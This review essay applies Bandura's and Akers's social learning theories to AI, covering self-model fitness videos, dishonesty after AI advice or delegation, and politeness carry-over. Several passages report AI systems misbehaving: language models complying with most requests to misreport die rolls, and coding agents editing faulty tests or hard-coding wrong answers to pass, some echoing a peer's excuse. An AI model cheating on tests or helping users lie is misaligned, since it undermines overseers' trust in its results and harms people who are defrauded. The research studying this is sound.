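| Second | Own double changing weight | 62 repetitions |
| | Stranger changing weight | 28 repetitions |
| Third | Own double running | 142 minutes in 24 hours |
| | Stranger running | 67 minutes in 24 hours |
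| | Own double standing around | 62 minutes in 24 hours |

Fox and Bailenson described the changes in weight as vicarious reinforcement. In the first two studies, however, the figure's weight depended on what the participant did. This is closer to direct feedback, like the score in a video game, than to seeing someone else rewarded. This feedback explains why gaining and losing weight worked about equally well in the second study. Weight gain punished people for standing still, so it was another reason to exercise. In the 1965 Bobo doll experiment, by contrast, the adult was punished for the act that children might copy.

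The third study is a better test of learning from a model because participants only watched, and the runner's weight did not change. The double had an effect only when it was both familiar and running. No participant guessed the purpose of the study, which makes it less likely that they told the researchers what the researchers wanted to hear.

But the size of the effect is hard to believe. An average of 142 minutes of exercise in a day is a lot even for active Californian students, and the reports varied so widely that a few enthusiasts could have raised the average considerably. Fox and Bailenson had no record of how much people had exercised before, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also relied on participants' memories instead of a step counter or a heart monitor.

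The evidence about identification is limited too. In the second study, participants rated how much the figure looked like them on a scale from 1 to 5, and the doubles averaged only 2.7, compared with 2.0 for the strangers. A double may have worked because people identified with it, or because a rough copy of their own face startled them and held their attention. Fox and Bailenson did not measure self-efficacy, so they could not tell whether the double made people more confident or simply reminded them to exercise.

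### AI-generated self-models for fitness

Software can now make a more convincing double without a headset. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI to put participants' faces on videos of fitter people doing crunches and wall-sits (holding a sitting position with the back against a wall). They call such a video a self-model because it shows people a version of themselves performing better than they currently can.

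Their first study lasted a week and had 28 participants. Nine watched their video before each exercise, ten heard an encouraging message in a cloned version of their own voice, and nine received ordinary instructions. Each day, everyone did as many crunches as they could and held a wall-sit for as long as possible. By the end of the week, the video group had improved at crunches by 62 percentage points more than the instruction group, measured against each person's first day. Its advantage on wall-sits was not statistically significant. The cloned voice made no reliable difference to either exercise.

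He and colleagues then tested the video against instructions over four weeks, with 31 people. In the last week, the video group's improvement since the first day was 31 percentage points greater on wall-sits and 28 points greater on crunches. For example, if people with instructions held a wall-sit for 50 per cent longer than on their first day, those with the video would have held it for 81 per cent longer. The video group improved faster for about two weeks but then slowed, and in the final week both groups improved at roughly the same rate.

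Questionnaire answers suggest why the advantage lasted after the novelty wore off. Enjoyment in the video group peaked during the first week and then fell, while confidence about exercising tended to rise over the month. One participant said of the video, "it feels like this is a body that I can achieve through training". Bandura's theory would predict this pattern, but confidence and fitness were both improving, so either could have caused the other.

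The failure of the cloned voice also fits Bandura's view that encouragement is a weak source of self-efficacy. But the comparison between encouragement and example is not fair, because crunches are easier to show than to describe. Several participants thought the voice sounded funny or unlike their own, and some forgot about it as soon as they began to exercise.

A more basic limitation is that no one in the study watched the same video with a stranger's face. The video may have helped by showing good technique or setting a clear target, and the participant's own face may have added nothing. Fox and Bailenson compared doubles with strangers, so the two studies together make identification a plausible explanation, but the newer study is not independent evidence for it.

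The results for the final week also come from only 15 of the 31 participants, because the rest had dropped out, and 18 of the original 31 had already been in the first study. Dropout probably doesn't explain the video group's advantage, since the people who stayed in the other group enjoyed exercise more than those who left it. But the researchers paid everyone for each week they completed, so the study cannot show how many people would keep watching such videos without pay.

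Self-models could still be useful in physiotherapy or in learning a sport, where people often doubt they can do what an expert shows them. Bandura's work on phobias suggests a better design than the flawless performances in these videos. The double could struggle a little, succeed, and stay slightly ahead of the person as they improve. One participant who had doubled her crunches still found the standard in the video out of reach, and a standard like that could eventually discourage people. A double that visibly loses weight after 36 arm exercises is also misleading, because a real body will not do the same. Bandura would also have advised people to practise with help at first and then alone, because their own success gives them the most reason to believe they can do it again.

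## Dishonesty after AI advice and delegation

Almost anyone could pad an expenses claim, but shame or fear of getting caught holds most people back. Seeing someone break a rule and get away with it can weaken this restraint, an effect Bandura called disinhibition. To detect it, researchers have to compare how often people break a rule they already understand. They cannot look for an unfamiliar act, as they did in the Bobo doll experiments.

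An AI system could also weaken people's restraint against dishonesty without setting an example for them to imitate. It might advise someone to lie, which gives them permission, or lie on their behalf, which puts some distance between them and the act.

### How people switch off self-blame

Bandura thought people refrain from wrongdoing because they fear other people's reactions and because they would blame themselves. Seeing someone misbehave without anyone objecting can weaken that fear. Television heroes, for example, often settle conflicts with violence and are admired for it. Self-blame is harder to escape because it does not depend on anyone else finding out. Bandura thought people usually deal with it by finding a reason why their moral standards don't apply to the case, so someone can behave much worse in one setting than in another without changing their principles.

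Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, described eight ways of doing this.

| Mechanism | What the person thinks | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | It serves a good purpose | A fundraiser has a chatbot invent a patient's story because the charity saves lives |
| Euphemism | It has a harmless name | A manager sets software to "maximise profit" and never uses the word "lie" |
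| Flattering comparison | Other people do worse | A student who had a chatbot write one page thinks of classmates who had it write ten |
| Displaced responsibility | Someone else told me to | A taxpayer blames a false return on a chatbot's advice |
| Diffused responsibility | We all did a little | Drivers follow an algorithm's suggestion to move elsewhere, which pushes up fares, and no driver feels to blame |
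| Discounted consequences | It does no real harm | A shop owner uses software that writes false reviews and never meets the customers who believe them |
| Dehumanisation | They are not really people | A landlord sees tenants only as figures in a pricing program |
| Blaming the victim | They brought it on themselves | A fraudster with a cloned voice thinks careless people deserve to lose money |

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) cites real cases of ride-sharing algorithms that created artificial price surges, a rental program that unlawfully fixed prices, and a writing tool that produced false reviews. The thoughts in the table and the other examples are invented.

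Bandura considered the first three mechanisms the most powerful because they can turn self-blame into pride. A fundraiser who lies for a good cause may feel better about herself afterwards. Laboratory studies support some of the other claims. People behaved more aggressively when researchers gave an assault a sanitised label, and Stanley Milgram found that people became less willing to obey orders to hurt someone as the victim's pain became more obvious.

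To measure moral disengagement, Bandura and colleagues asked 799 pupils aged 10 to 15 near Rome whether they agreed with 32 excuses, four for each of eight mechanisms. Pupils who accepted more excuses tended to be more aggressive and delinquent. But the excuses may not have come first, since a child who has been fighting has a reason to adopt them afterwards. The researchers concluded that moral justification and vilifying the victim mattered most, which is hard to establish with this questionnaire because the answers formed a single scale rather than one for each mechanism.

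### Role model, adviser, partner and delegate

In 2021, Nils Köbis, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan reviewed how AI systems might lead people to break ethical rules. They distinguished four roles that a person or a machine can play and judged how worrying AI was in each.

An AI role model breaks a rule where others can see. Of the four roles, this is the only one that clearly involves observational learning, and it concerned the reviewers least. Adults, unlike children, had mostly resisted conforming to machines in experiments like the one with three NAO robots, though none of the experiments on adults had tested moral behaviour. The reviewers also pointed out that people may copy a machine without knowing it, as when a trader imitates a manipulative strategy used by a trading program.

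The reviewers thought an AI adviser that recommends breaking a rule might be as corrupting as a human one, but they relied mainly on one experiment. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), two people each rolled a die and reported the result, and they earned money only if the reported numbers matched. Before reporting, the first player read advice from either a person or an AI system. The AI advice was as corrupting as the human advice.

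People cheat more when they break a rule with a partner than when they act alone, partly because they can tell themselves they are helping each other. It is unclear whether they would feel this way about a machine, which has no use for the money. People also respond less emotionally to machines, which might reduce their guilt or might make cheating harder to justify as kindness. The reviewers acknowledged that much of their discussion of partners was speculative.

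Researchers were most worried about AI systems acting as delegates, carrying out dishonest acts on someone's behalf. A person can give an AI system a goal, avoid asking how the system will reach it, and never meet anyone it harms. Much of the evidence for this concern came from studies of people delegating to other people. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes one such experiment, in which participants chose someone to decide how much to donate for them and tended to pick whoever would donate the least.

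### Advice to lie about a die roll

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, tested advice in a simpler game with 1,817 people. Each participant rolled a die in private and reported the number. Reporting a one earned 50 pence and reporting a six earned £3, but only one in ten participants received the money. Because the rolls were private, the researchers could detect lying only across a group, not in any individual. Honest reports should average 3.5, and 16.7 per cent of them should be sixes.

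The excess of sixes also gives a rough estimate of how many people told the biggest possible lie. Five-sixths of participants should roll something other than a six. If a share L of these people claim a six anyway, and nobody who rolls a six reports less, then:

share of sixes reported = 1/6 + (5/6 × L)

With no advice, 20.7 per cent of participants reported a six, so L was about 5 per cent. The table gives the results for people who did not know whether a person or an AI system had written their advice. The last column applies the formula to the researchers' figures.

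| Advice | Average report | Reported a six | Estimated share of other rolls reported as six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% | 5% |
| Honest, from AI | 4.00 | 21.9% | 6% |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19.3% | 3% |
| Dishonest, from AI | 4.59 | 32.4% | 19% |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 | 38.9% | 27% |

People lied even without advice, but mostly in moderation. The average report was almost 0.5 too high. False sixes at a rate of 5 per cent would raise it by only about 0.1, so many people must have falsely claimed a four or a five instead. Dishonest advice led to more and bolder lies. The difference in the share of sixes between human and AI advice was not statistically significant.

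Honest advice had no detectable effect, although the average reported die roll would have fallen by almost half a point if everyone had been honest. This is probably because people who inflate a die roll already know they shouldn't, so a reminder adds little. Advice to lie gives them another opinion that lying is all right, which they didn't have before.

Telling participants the source of the advice made no difference either. Those who knew their dishonest advice came from an AI system reported an average of 4.61, almost the same as those who did not know. Participants who had to guess the source were right half the time, no better than chance.

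This similarity between human and AI advice is partly a result of the design. Leib and colleagues first paid 367 people to write advice, with a bonus that depended on whether a reader followed it. They used these texts to train GPT-J, a small language model released in 2021, and put its output and the human texts through the same quality checks, so the AI advice was a filtered imitation of the human advice. The experiment is a fair test of whether people discount advice because a machine wrote it, and the participants did not. It cannot show how often an AI system would recommend lying without being trained to. Current systems write far more persuasively than GPT-J, but they may also refuse to give such advice. An assistant that flatters its users might give permission more subtly, by approving of a plan the user already had.

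After reporting their numbers, participants answered questions about lying in the game. Among those who knew the source of their advice, people who had read dishonest advice thought inflated reports were more common (76 out of 100, compared with 67 for honest advice) and more justifiable (41 compared with 28). But they did not shift much blame to the adviser. On a scale from 0 (I am fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is fully responsible), the average was 28 for AI advice and 27 for human advice.

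People who thought inflated reports were common or justifiable also tended to report higher numbers, while those who blamed the adviser more did not. Dishonest advice therefore seems to work more by making the lie seem justified than by shifting blame to the adviser. However, people who have just lied for money have a motive to decide that lying is common, so their answers may partly be excuses made up afterwards.

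Participants in this experiment had no model to imitate. The researchers told those who knew the source of the advice that the advisers had not played the game, and nobody saw an adviser roll a die, lie or collect a prize. The advice gave participants permission to lie and a reason to do so. To test disinhibition, researchers could have some people watch an AI system overreport its die rolls and keep the winnings, while others watch the same system lose everything for doing so.

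### Letting a machine report the roll

Köbis and colleagues tested delegation with a different version of the game. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned between 1 and 6 cents for each number they reported. The researchers knew what every participant had seen, so they could identify individual liars. People are more honest in this version, presumably because they realise someone could check.

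In the first study, 597 people either reported their die rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Some gave the program a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2". Others trained it by choosing a set of example reports that was honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. A third group turned a dial with seven settings from "maximise accuracy" to "maximise profit". In the second study, which had 801 participants, those offered a program could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The results were nearly the same in both studies.

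| How the rolls were reported | Share of people who chose full honesty |
|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a program following the participant's rules | About 75% |
| By a program trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| By a program with a goal the participant set on a dial | About 15% |

Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" has spelled out a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a preference and left the program to work out which numbers to change. Köbis and colleagues argue that vaguer methods like the dial let people profit from cheating without seeing themselves as cheats. They connect this with moral disengagement, and the dial does combine a euphemism with displaced responsibility.

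The methods clearly affected how much people cheated, but the fall from 95 to 15 per cent exaggerates the differences between them. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been "honest" 14 per cent of the time, almost the figure in the table. Random choice among three sets of examples would give 33 per cent. Someone who set the dial one notch away from full accuracy may also have seen this as a reasonable compromise rather than cheating. The main findings still held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

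It is also unclear whether participants felt less guilty. The researchers asked about moral emotions at the end of each study but found no clear pattern in the answers. The low stakes may also have affected the results, since participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating.

In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or an AI system. Participants judged that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some dishonesty, with no reliable difference between those for humans and those for machines. This suggests that the dial encouraged cheating because it was vague, not because a machine was involved. Nobody in these studies used a dial to instruct a person, but an employer who tells a salesman to hit a target without asking how is giving a similarly vague instruction.

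The larger difference was between human and AI agents. When asked to cheat as much as possible, about half of the human agents reported honestly, although they lost money by doing so. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of such requests, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. A general reminder about honesty had little effect on most of the systems. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. Companies have since replaced these systems with newer ones, so the exact rates may not apply to the systems people use now.

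Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a task closer to real life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 per cent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax. Those instructing a machine asked it to declare 83 per cent of their income on average, while those instructing a person asked for 85 per cent. Machines again complied with requests for full cheating more often than people did, though less often than in the die game.

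These results can be explained without imitation. Delegating to the program distanced participants from the cheating, and they decided how much to cheat before the program had done anything. The training examples were the closest thing to a model they could imitate, because they showed what dishonest reports looked like, but participants saw honest examples beside them. Participants who used the dial saw no examples and cheated more than those who did.

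Distance can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found this in a game where members of a group must contribute enough to prevent a loss for everyone. People who choose a program's strategy in advance may be less tempted to hold back when others do. The same paper describes an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine as with a person. These people were neither imitating the machine nor delegating to it. They may have cheated more because they were spared the embarrassment of lying to someone.

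In *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, Alekseev and Strobel (2026) distinguish studies that use an AI system built for the experiment from those that use a real product. The dial experiment is of the first kind. Its dishonesty setting let researchers control exactly what the system did, but few people will ever use a system with such a setting. The later experiments used real products in an artificial task. A study of what people ask their own AI assistants to do with real tax returns would be more convincing, but people would be reluctant to take part.

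### Whether AI advice works as an excuse

In October 2024 a lawyer submitted documents containing false information after relying on AI tools, and a judge recommended a fine of $15,000. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) cites this case as background for an experiment on whether people punish someone less if that person followed bad advice.

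In the first part of the study, 60 people chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Some had read advice from a person or from GPT-4 to make the selfish or the generous choice. Another 633 people, the evaluators, then learned what advice a person had received and what that person chose. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishment, with each point spent taking three from the person they were judging. Because punishing cost the evaluators money, their decisions are more informative than answers to a question about blame.

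| Advice before the selfish choice | Points evaluators spent | Points the selfish person lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 16 |
| Selfish, from AI | 4.3 | 13 |
| Selfish, from a person | 4.4 | 13 |
| Generous, from AI | 6.0 | 18 |
| Generous, from a person | 6.2 | 19 |

Evaluators punished selfish behavior about a fifth less when the person had received selfish advice, regardless of the source of the advice. They punished it more harshly when the person had ignored generous advice. They may have assumed that someone who was selfish against advice was more intent on being selfish than someone who had been talked into it.

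When people had followed advice, evaluators assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one. The difference for selfish choices was only two points on a 100-point scale, and evaluators may not have thought it worth paying for. They also divided responsibility between the person and the adviser but could punish only the person, which may have led them to think less about the adviser when punishing.

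The evaluators never read the advice, so they could not judge whether it would have persuaded a reasonable person. Each evaluator also judged ten combinations of advice and choice, which may have made them pay more attention to the advice than if they had judged only one.

This experiment concerns the first of Bandura's two sources of restraint, the fear of how others will react. People who blame AI advice can expect a little leniency, but they would still lose most of what they would lose without the excuse. The experiment did not test whether expecting leniency makes people more selfish. It also gave participants no model to imitate, since neither group watched an adviser do anything.

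### Akers's social learning theory of crime

Criminologists use the name "social learning theory" for a different theory, which Ronald Akers developed from the work of Edwin Sutherland. In 1947 Sutherland argued that people learn crime by communicating with others, who teach them how to commit an offence and the attitudes and excuses that make it seem acceptable. Akers added ideas from the psychology of learning, and his version has four parts.

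**Differential association** refers to the people someone spends time with, and how often, how long and how closely. **Definitions** are the beliefs that make an act seem right, wrong or excusable. **Differential reinforcement** is the balance of rewards and punishments that someone has received or expects. **Imitation** is copying a model's behavior after observing it and its consequences.

A new salesman might learn to exaggerate his expenses from his colleagues. He has lunch with them every day (association), and they tell him the company expects exaggerated claims (a definition). He sees one of them add a taxi ride that never happened and does the same (imitation). He gets £20 and nobody complains (reinforcement). Akers thought imitation mattered most at the start, while rewards did more to keep the behaviour going.

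Imitation is therefore only one part of Akers's theory, whereas Bandura made observational learning the centre of his. The two theories overlap most in their accounts of excuses. In 1957 Gresham Sykes and David Matza listed "techniques of neutralization", such as denying that anyone was hurt, which let offenders break a rule they still accept. These techniques resemble Bandura's mechanisms of moral disengagement. In Akers's theory, people can also learn an excuse from their companions along with the act.

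Criminology has consistently found that delinquents tend to have delinquent friends, and few of its findings are more consistent. But people choose their friends, so the resemblance may have come before the friendship, as it may with influencers and their followers. Studies that follow friendship networks over time suggest that both selection and influence contribute. It is even harder to tell whether people adopt their friends' excuses or only their behaviour.

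### A test with AI agents as the peers

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, avoided the problem of selection by studying AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to carry out tasks. They formed 420 teams, 60 for each of seven AI systems. Each team had three agents based on the same system and a fourth member whose behaviour the researchers had scripted.

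Every agent had to write a short program that would pass five tests, but the fifth test contradicted the instructions. For example, one task asked for a program that identifies leap years, and the fifth test wrongly treated 1900 as one. An agent could pass only by editing the test or making its program give the wrong answer for that case. The researchers counted either as cheating. They also told the agents that three earlier attempts had failed and that the team leader had criticised them.

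After all three agents had run the tests once, the fourth member of some teams posted in the team's chat that it had cheated on its own faulty test and that everyone did so. In other teams, it posted that it had left the test failing and reported the problem. In the rest, it posted nothing.

| AI system | Cheated, silent peer | Cheated, honest peer | Cheated, cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
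| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | 63% | 56% | 66% |

Both overall differences were statistically significant when the researchers compared agents that used the same system and worked on the same task, but most of the change came from DeepSeek agents. Among 420 agents, the cheating peer led to 14 more cheats than the silent one, and cheats by DeepSeek agents alone rose by 12. DeepSeek agents also accounted for 20 of the 30 cheats that the honest peer prevented. Among Kimi agents, cheating fell slightly after either message. The honest example had the larger effect overall, perhaps because many agents were already cheating, which left little room for a bad example to increase it.

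Timing explains some of the differences between systems. Most GPT-5.6 Sol agents had cheated before the fourth member posted anything, and none of them opened the chat. DeepSeek and Qwen agents usually tried an honest solution first, so when the message arrived they still had to decide whether to cheat.

Some agents also repeated the peer's excuse. Among agents that cheated, 13.7 per cent of those that could read the cheating peer's message described cheating as normal or standard, compared with 3.4 per cent of those with a silent peer. Among DeepSeek agents, the figures were 36 and 2 per cent. Several wrote that they were following the team's norm, although they had seen only one teammate admit to cheating. Two AI systems identified these statements. A human who checked a sample agreed with them only moderately well, but found a larger difference between the groups.

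Ozer and colleagues had also expected agents to discuss their tasks less if told that a human auditor would read the chat. Instead, the share that discussed their tasks against instructions rose from 3.2 to 6.3 per cent. Many of these posts pointed out the faulty test, so the agents may have used the chat to report it.

The fourth member's two-sentence message described the cheating, explained how to do it and excused it. It was therefore both a symbolic model and a source of permission, which makes this experiment closer to disinhibition than the studies of advice and delegation are. The experiment cannot separate the effects of what Akers calls imitation and definitions, because that would require one message that only described the cheating and another that only excused it.

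Ozer and colleagues see the results as support for Sutherland's claim that rule-breaking spreads through communication. The results do support it for some AI agents, but they provide little direct evidence about people, because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including many stories in which someone goes along with a dishonest group. An agent may repeat this pattern without anything like the fear, shame or wish to belong that affects a person. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) asks whether criminologists can assume that machines will mimic humans, and whether theories of human crime will fit them. The range from 0 to 100 per cent in the table is a good reason for doubt, since it suggests that how a company trained its system matters much more than what a teammate writes.

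The agents also lacked most of what Akers thought made peers influential. They had no friendship with the fourth member, no history of rewards for cheating together and no reputation to protect, and they received only one message, while a teenager might hear thousands. Random assignment removed the effect of choosing one's friends, but these agents did not choose friends in the first place. To find out whether people pick up dishonesty from human or artificial companions, researchers still need to assign companions to people at random and then give those people a private chance to cheat.

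## How talking to assistants affects the way people treat each other

People who talk to an AI system every day may start to treat their family and colleagues differently, an effect researchers call carry-over. The review *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* notes that most studies examine only how people react to the machine, such as whether they like or trust it. It describes the evidence on carry-over as limited and sometimes indirect.

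Talking to an assistant could affect how someone treats other people in at least three ways. Suppose a man talks to an assistant about a quarrel with his sister and then speaks sharply to her. He might be copying the way the assistant talks, he might have got used to giving orders to something that never objects, or the assistant might have told him he was right. Only the first is imitation, and it is the least likely explanation for his sharpness, because assistants are nearly always polite. If people mainly imitated assistants, heavy users should become more courteous.

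### Insults to female-voiced assistants

In 2017, journalists reported that Alexa, Siri, Cortana and Google Assistant gave coy or submissive replies to insults and sexual requests. Most of these assistants had female voices, so critics feared the replies encouraged users to abuse women. UNESCO named a 2019 report *I'd Blush if I Could* after one of Siri's replies to an insult.

Companies responded by making the assistants firmer and less feminine. Amazon added a statement to Alexa's guidelines that the assistant has no gender, and in 2021 Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default. In 2022 Unilever's beauty brand Lux released an add-on that made Alexa and Google Assistant answer insults with insults. In 2024 Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released an add-on that explains to abusive users why their comments are sexist.

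Lima and Morisseau (2025) argue in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* that nobody knows how big a problem the abuse of assistants is. Companies do not publish people's conversations with assistants, so researchers have written their own insults and recorded the replies, or asked people to rate such exchanges. These studies show how assistants respond to abuse, but not how often people abuse them or why. Some insults may be jokes. Amazon's European websites offer several free add-ons that make Alexa tease or insult its owner, so at least some people enjoy such exchanges.

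It is unclear whether people who insult assistants go on to insult other people. In a 2008 study of conversations with the chatbot Jabberwacky, De Angeli and Brahnam found far more abuse than people normally direct at one another, and concluded that users knew their words were harmless. People who know this may well behave differently when their words can hurt someone. Strait and colleagues found in 2018 that people who were abusive towards robots were also more abusive in their other tweets, but attributed both kinds of abuse to antisocial tendencies.

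Lima and Morisseau compare the worry about people insulting assistants to the worry about violent video games, which they think research has largely dispelled. But studies of those games could not rule out a small effect, and there is much less research on insulting assistants. The lack of data is a good reason to doubt confident claims of harm, but harm is still possible.

Lima and Morisseau think firmer replies from assistants could make things worse. People who feel that someone is trying to control them may do the opposite to assert their freedom, which psychologists call reactance. Lima and Morisseau cite a study in which 1,486 Chinese students found flattering stereotypes of women patronising and reacted badly to them. That study did not involve assistants, so the prediction of a backlash lacks direct evidence.

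Studies of machines that object to abuse have had more mixed results. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes work by Bonfert and colleagues in which voice assistants graciously corrected users and made them more polite, though users who felt morally judged could resist. Lima and Morisseau cite an experiment by Winkle and colleagues in which a robot's feminist responses made it more credible to girls and reduced gender bias in boys. Mild correction therefore seems more likely to work than the insults in the Lux add-on.

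Bandura's theory suggests that insults to assistants may have more influence on people who overhear them. A boy who hears his father call Alexa a sexist name, and hears a coy reply, has watched a man insult a female voice without bad consequences. This could weaken the boy's restraint, but his model would be his father, not Alexa. Lima and Morisseau similarly say that sexist remarks to an assistant in front of other people may make sexism towards real women seem normal. A firm reply might do more good when the boy is listening, because he would see his father rebuked without feeling rebuked himself.

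### Children and the magic word

Parents have worried that children who bark orders at a smart speaker will do the same to people. An assistant works equally well without a "please", as *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023) points out, so users often make abrupt requests. Amazon and Google responded with features that reward children for saying "please" or remind them to say it. According to the University of Michigan's *Will Alexa ruin your kids?* (2018), many psychologists thought parents were worrying too much.

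Children learn early to speak differently to different people, which is one reason to doubt that habits from talking to assistants carry over to conversations with people. Even two-year-olds explain themselves differently to a stranger than to a parent. Cohn, Barreda and colleagues (2024), in *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, found that children and adults in the United States also spoke differently to Alexa than to a person, generally putting more effort into their speech to the device. But people who have two ways of speaking can still sometimes mix them up.

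Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, tested whether children carry habits from an agent over to people by teaching them one they could not have learned elsewhere. Twenty-two children aged five to ten chatted with an animated character on a tablet, while a hidden researcher supplied the character's words. The character said that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. It then occasionally slowed to about a fifth of its normal speed. Fourteen children used the word at the first opportunity, and the other eight needed one to three reminders.

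The children then talked to a second character, to a parent and to a researcher, each of whom sometimes slowed their speech without mentioning the word. The parents tried it again at home and reported what happened. A few parents forgot or were unable to do their part, so the totals differ.

| Who spoke slowly | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| Second character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
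| Parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |

The children easily learned to say "bungo" and used it at home too, but they used it differently with different listeners. They said it matter-of-factly to the characters, whereas 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent in the laboratory did so playfully or affectionately. One girl laughed and told her mother, "You're not a robot!" Most children waited politely for the researcher to finish the slow question, even though many had just used the word with a parent.

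Hiniker and colleagues concluded that children take into account who they are talking to. That is probably right, but every child met the researcher last, in an interview, and the researcher slowed down for only three questions. Some children may have been tired of the game by then. No children in the study learned the word from a person, so it cannot show whether children carry a word into other conversations more or less readily when they learn it from a machine.

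Learning a nonsense word is also different from picking up bad manners. Children almost certainly knew that "bungo" belonged to the robots, which is why saying it to a parent was funny. Bad manners might carry over more easily, because a child who has stopped saying "please" may not notice. But they might also carry over less easily, because "bungo" was useful and new, while most children already have years of practice at asking people politely. No larger study of carry-over in children seems to have followed, so there is little evidence on whether months of giving orders to a smart speaker affect their manners.

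The character told the children to say "bungo" to hurry it along, and they found that saying it worked. This was not imitation in the ordinary sense, because the character did not use the word to hurry anyone else. Bandura would count the instruction as verbal modelling, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from the effects of the reward and the practice.

### What a required "please" teaches

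An experiment with adults suggests that making people say "please" to a machine may teach them the word without making them more polite. In *Fresh Start* (Wen, Hanson and colleagues, 2023), 69 people ran an imaginary food delivery service with a humanoid robot called Pepper and two human drivers. For each of ten orders, participants told Pepper which dish the kitchen should prepare, then sent a driver to an address. Each participant had to use a randomly assigned phrase to get Pepper's attention, but could talk to the drivers however they liked.

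Wen and colleagues measured politeness partly by counting indirect requests, such as "Could you tell the kitchen to make a cheeseburger?" English speakers usually find these more polite than direct commands, even ones that start with "please."

| Required phrase | Indirect requests to the robot | Requests to drivers that included "please" |
|---|---|---|
| "Hey Pepper" | 68% | 14% |
| "Excuse me Pepper" | 74% | 29% |
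| "Pepper please" | 27% | 46% |

People who had to say "Pepper please" to the robot Pepper mostly gave it commands. The researchers think this is because a command naturally follows the phrase, as in "Pepper, please tell the kitchen to make a cheeseburger". It is easier to follow "Excuse me Pepper" or even "Hey Pepper" with a question.

The habit of giving commands did not carry over to the drivers. Participants used indirect requests with them 74 to 86 per cent of the time, and the phrase they used with Pepper made no detectable difference. Participants did carry over the word "please", as the data were about seven times as likely if "Pepper please" and "Hey Pepper" had different effects on the use of "please" with the drivers than if they had the same effect. The results for "Excuse me Pepper" fell between those for the other two phrases and were inconclusive.

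Pepper only confirmed each order, so it did not set an example for participants to copy. They had said "please" themselves a few seconds earlier, which made the word come to mind more easily. The task took five to seven minutes, and Wen and colleagues did not test whether anyone said "please" more often afterwards. They also had no group that dealt only with people, so "Pepper please" may have encouraged the word or "Hey Pepper" may have discouraged it.

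Wen and colleagues ran an earlier version of the experiment online by text and found that indirect requests carried over there too. Between 6 and 44 per cent of participants' requests to people were indirect, far fewer than in the face-to-face version. They suggest that facing a real person makes almost everyone polite, which leaves little room for a machine to have an effect, and that online participants may not have believed the "people" were human. If being face to face keeps people polite, carry-over should be most likely in emails and chat messages, which are also most like conversations with an AI system.

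### From angry prompts to harsh emails

*No Universal Courtesy* describes an experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues in which the 1,684 participants tended to become less polite to an AI system as a session went on. The experiment did not examine how they treated anyone else afterwards.

Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) examined this in *How Human Is AI?* by having 200 Americans who supervised other people at work use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for two tasks. The first task was to write a public statement for a company whose toys had led to health complaints. After ChatGPT's first draft, participants asked for improvements twice, in a randomly assigned tone. Some praised ChatGPT and told it to feel proud, some blamed it and told it to feel ashamed, some expressed anger, and some stayed neutral. They did the same in the second task, asking for advice on whether the company should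 warn its customers.

Each participant then wrote a short email to an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who had admitted to forgetting an important product test. The researchers banned AI use for this email and hid an instruction in the task, in white text, to include the word "oblivious". Participants would not see the instruction, but they would copy it if they pasted the task into an AI system. The researchers discarded the 19 emails that contained the word, leaving 151.

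| Average rating of the email | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| Hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

These differences are fairly large. The gap in negative emotion is about 0.7 standard deviations, so the average email from someone who had blamed ChatGPT was more negative than roughly three-quarters of the emails from people who had praised it. Email length does not explain the results.

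But Bernays and colleagues reported significant differences in the emails only between blame and praise, so blaming ChatGPT may have made people harsher, or praising it may have made them kinder. The researchers reported no such effect for anger. This counts against the idea that people became hostile through practice, because those who expressed anger had practised hostility too.

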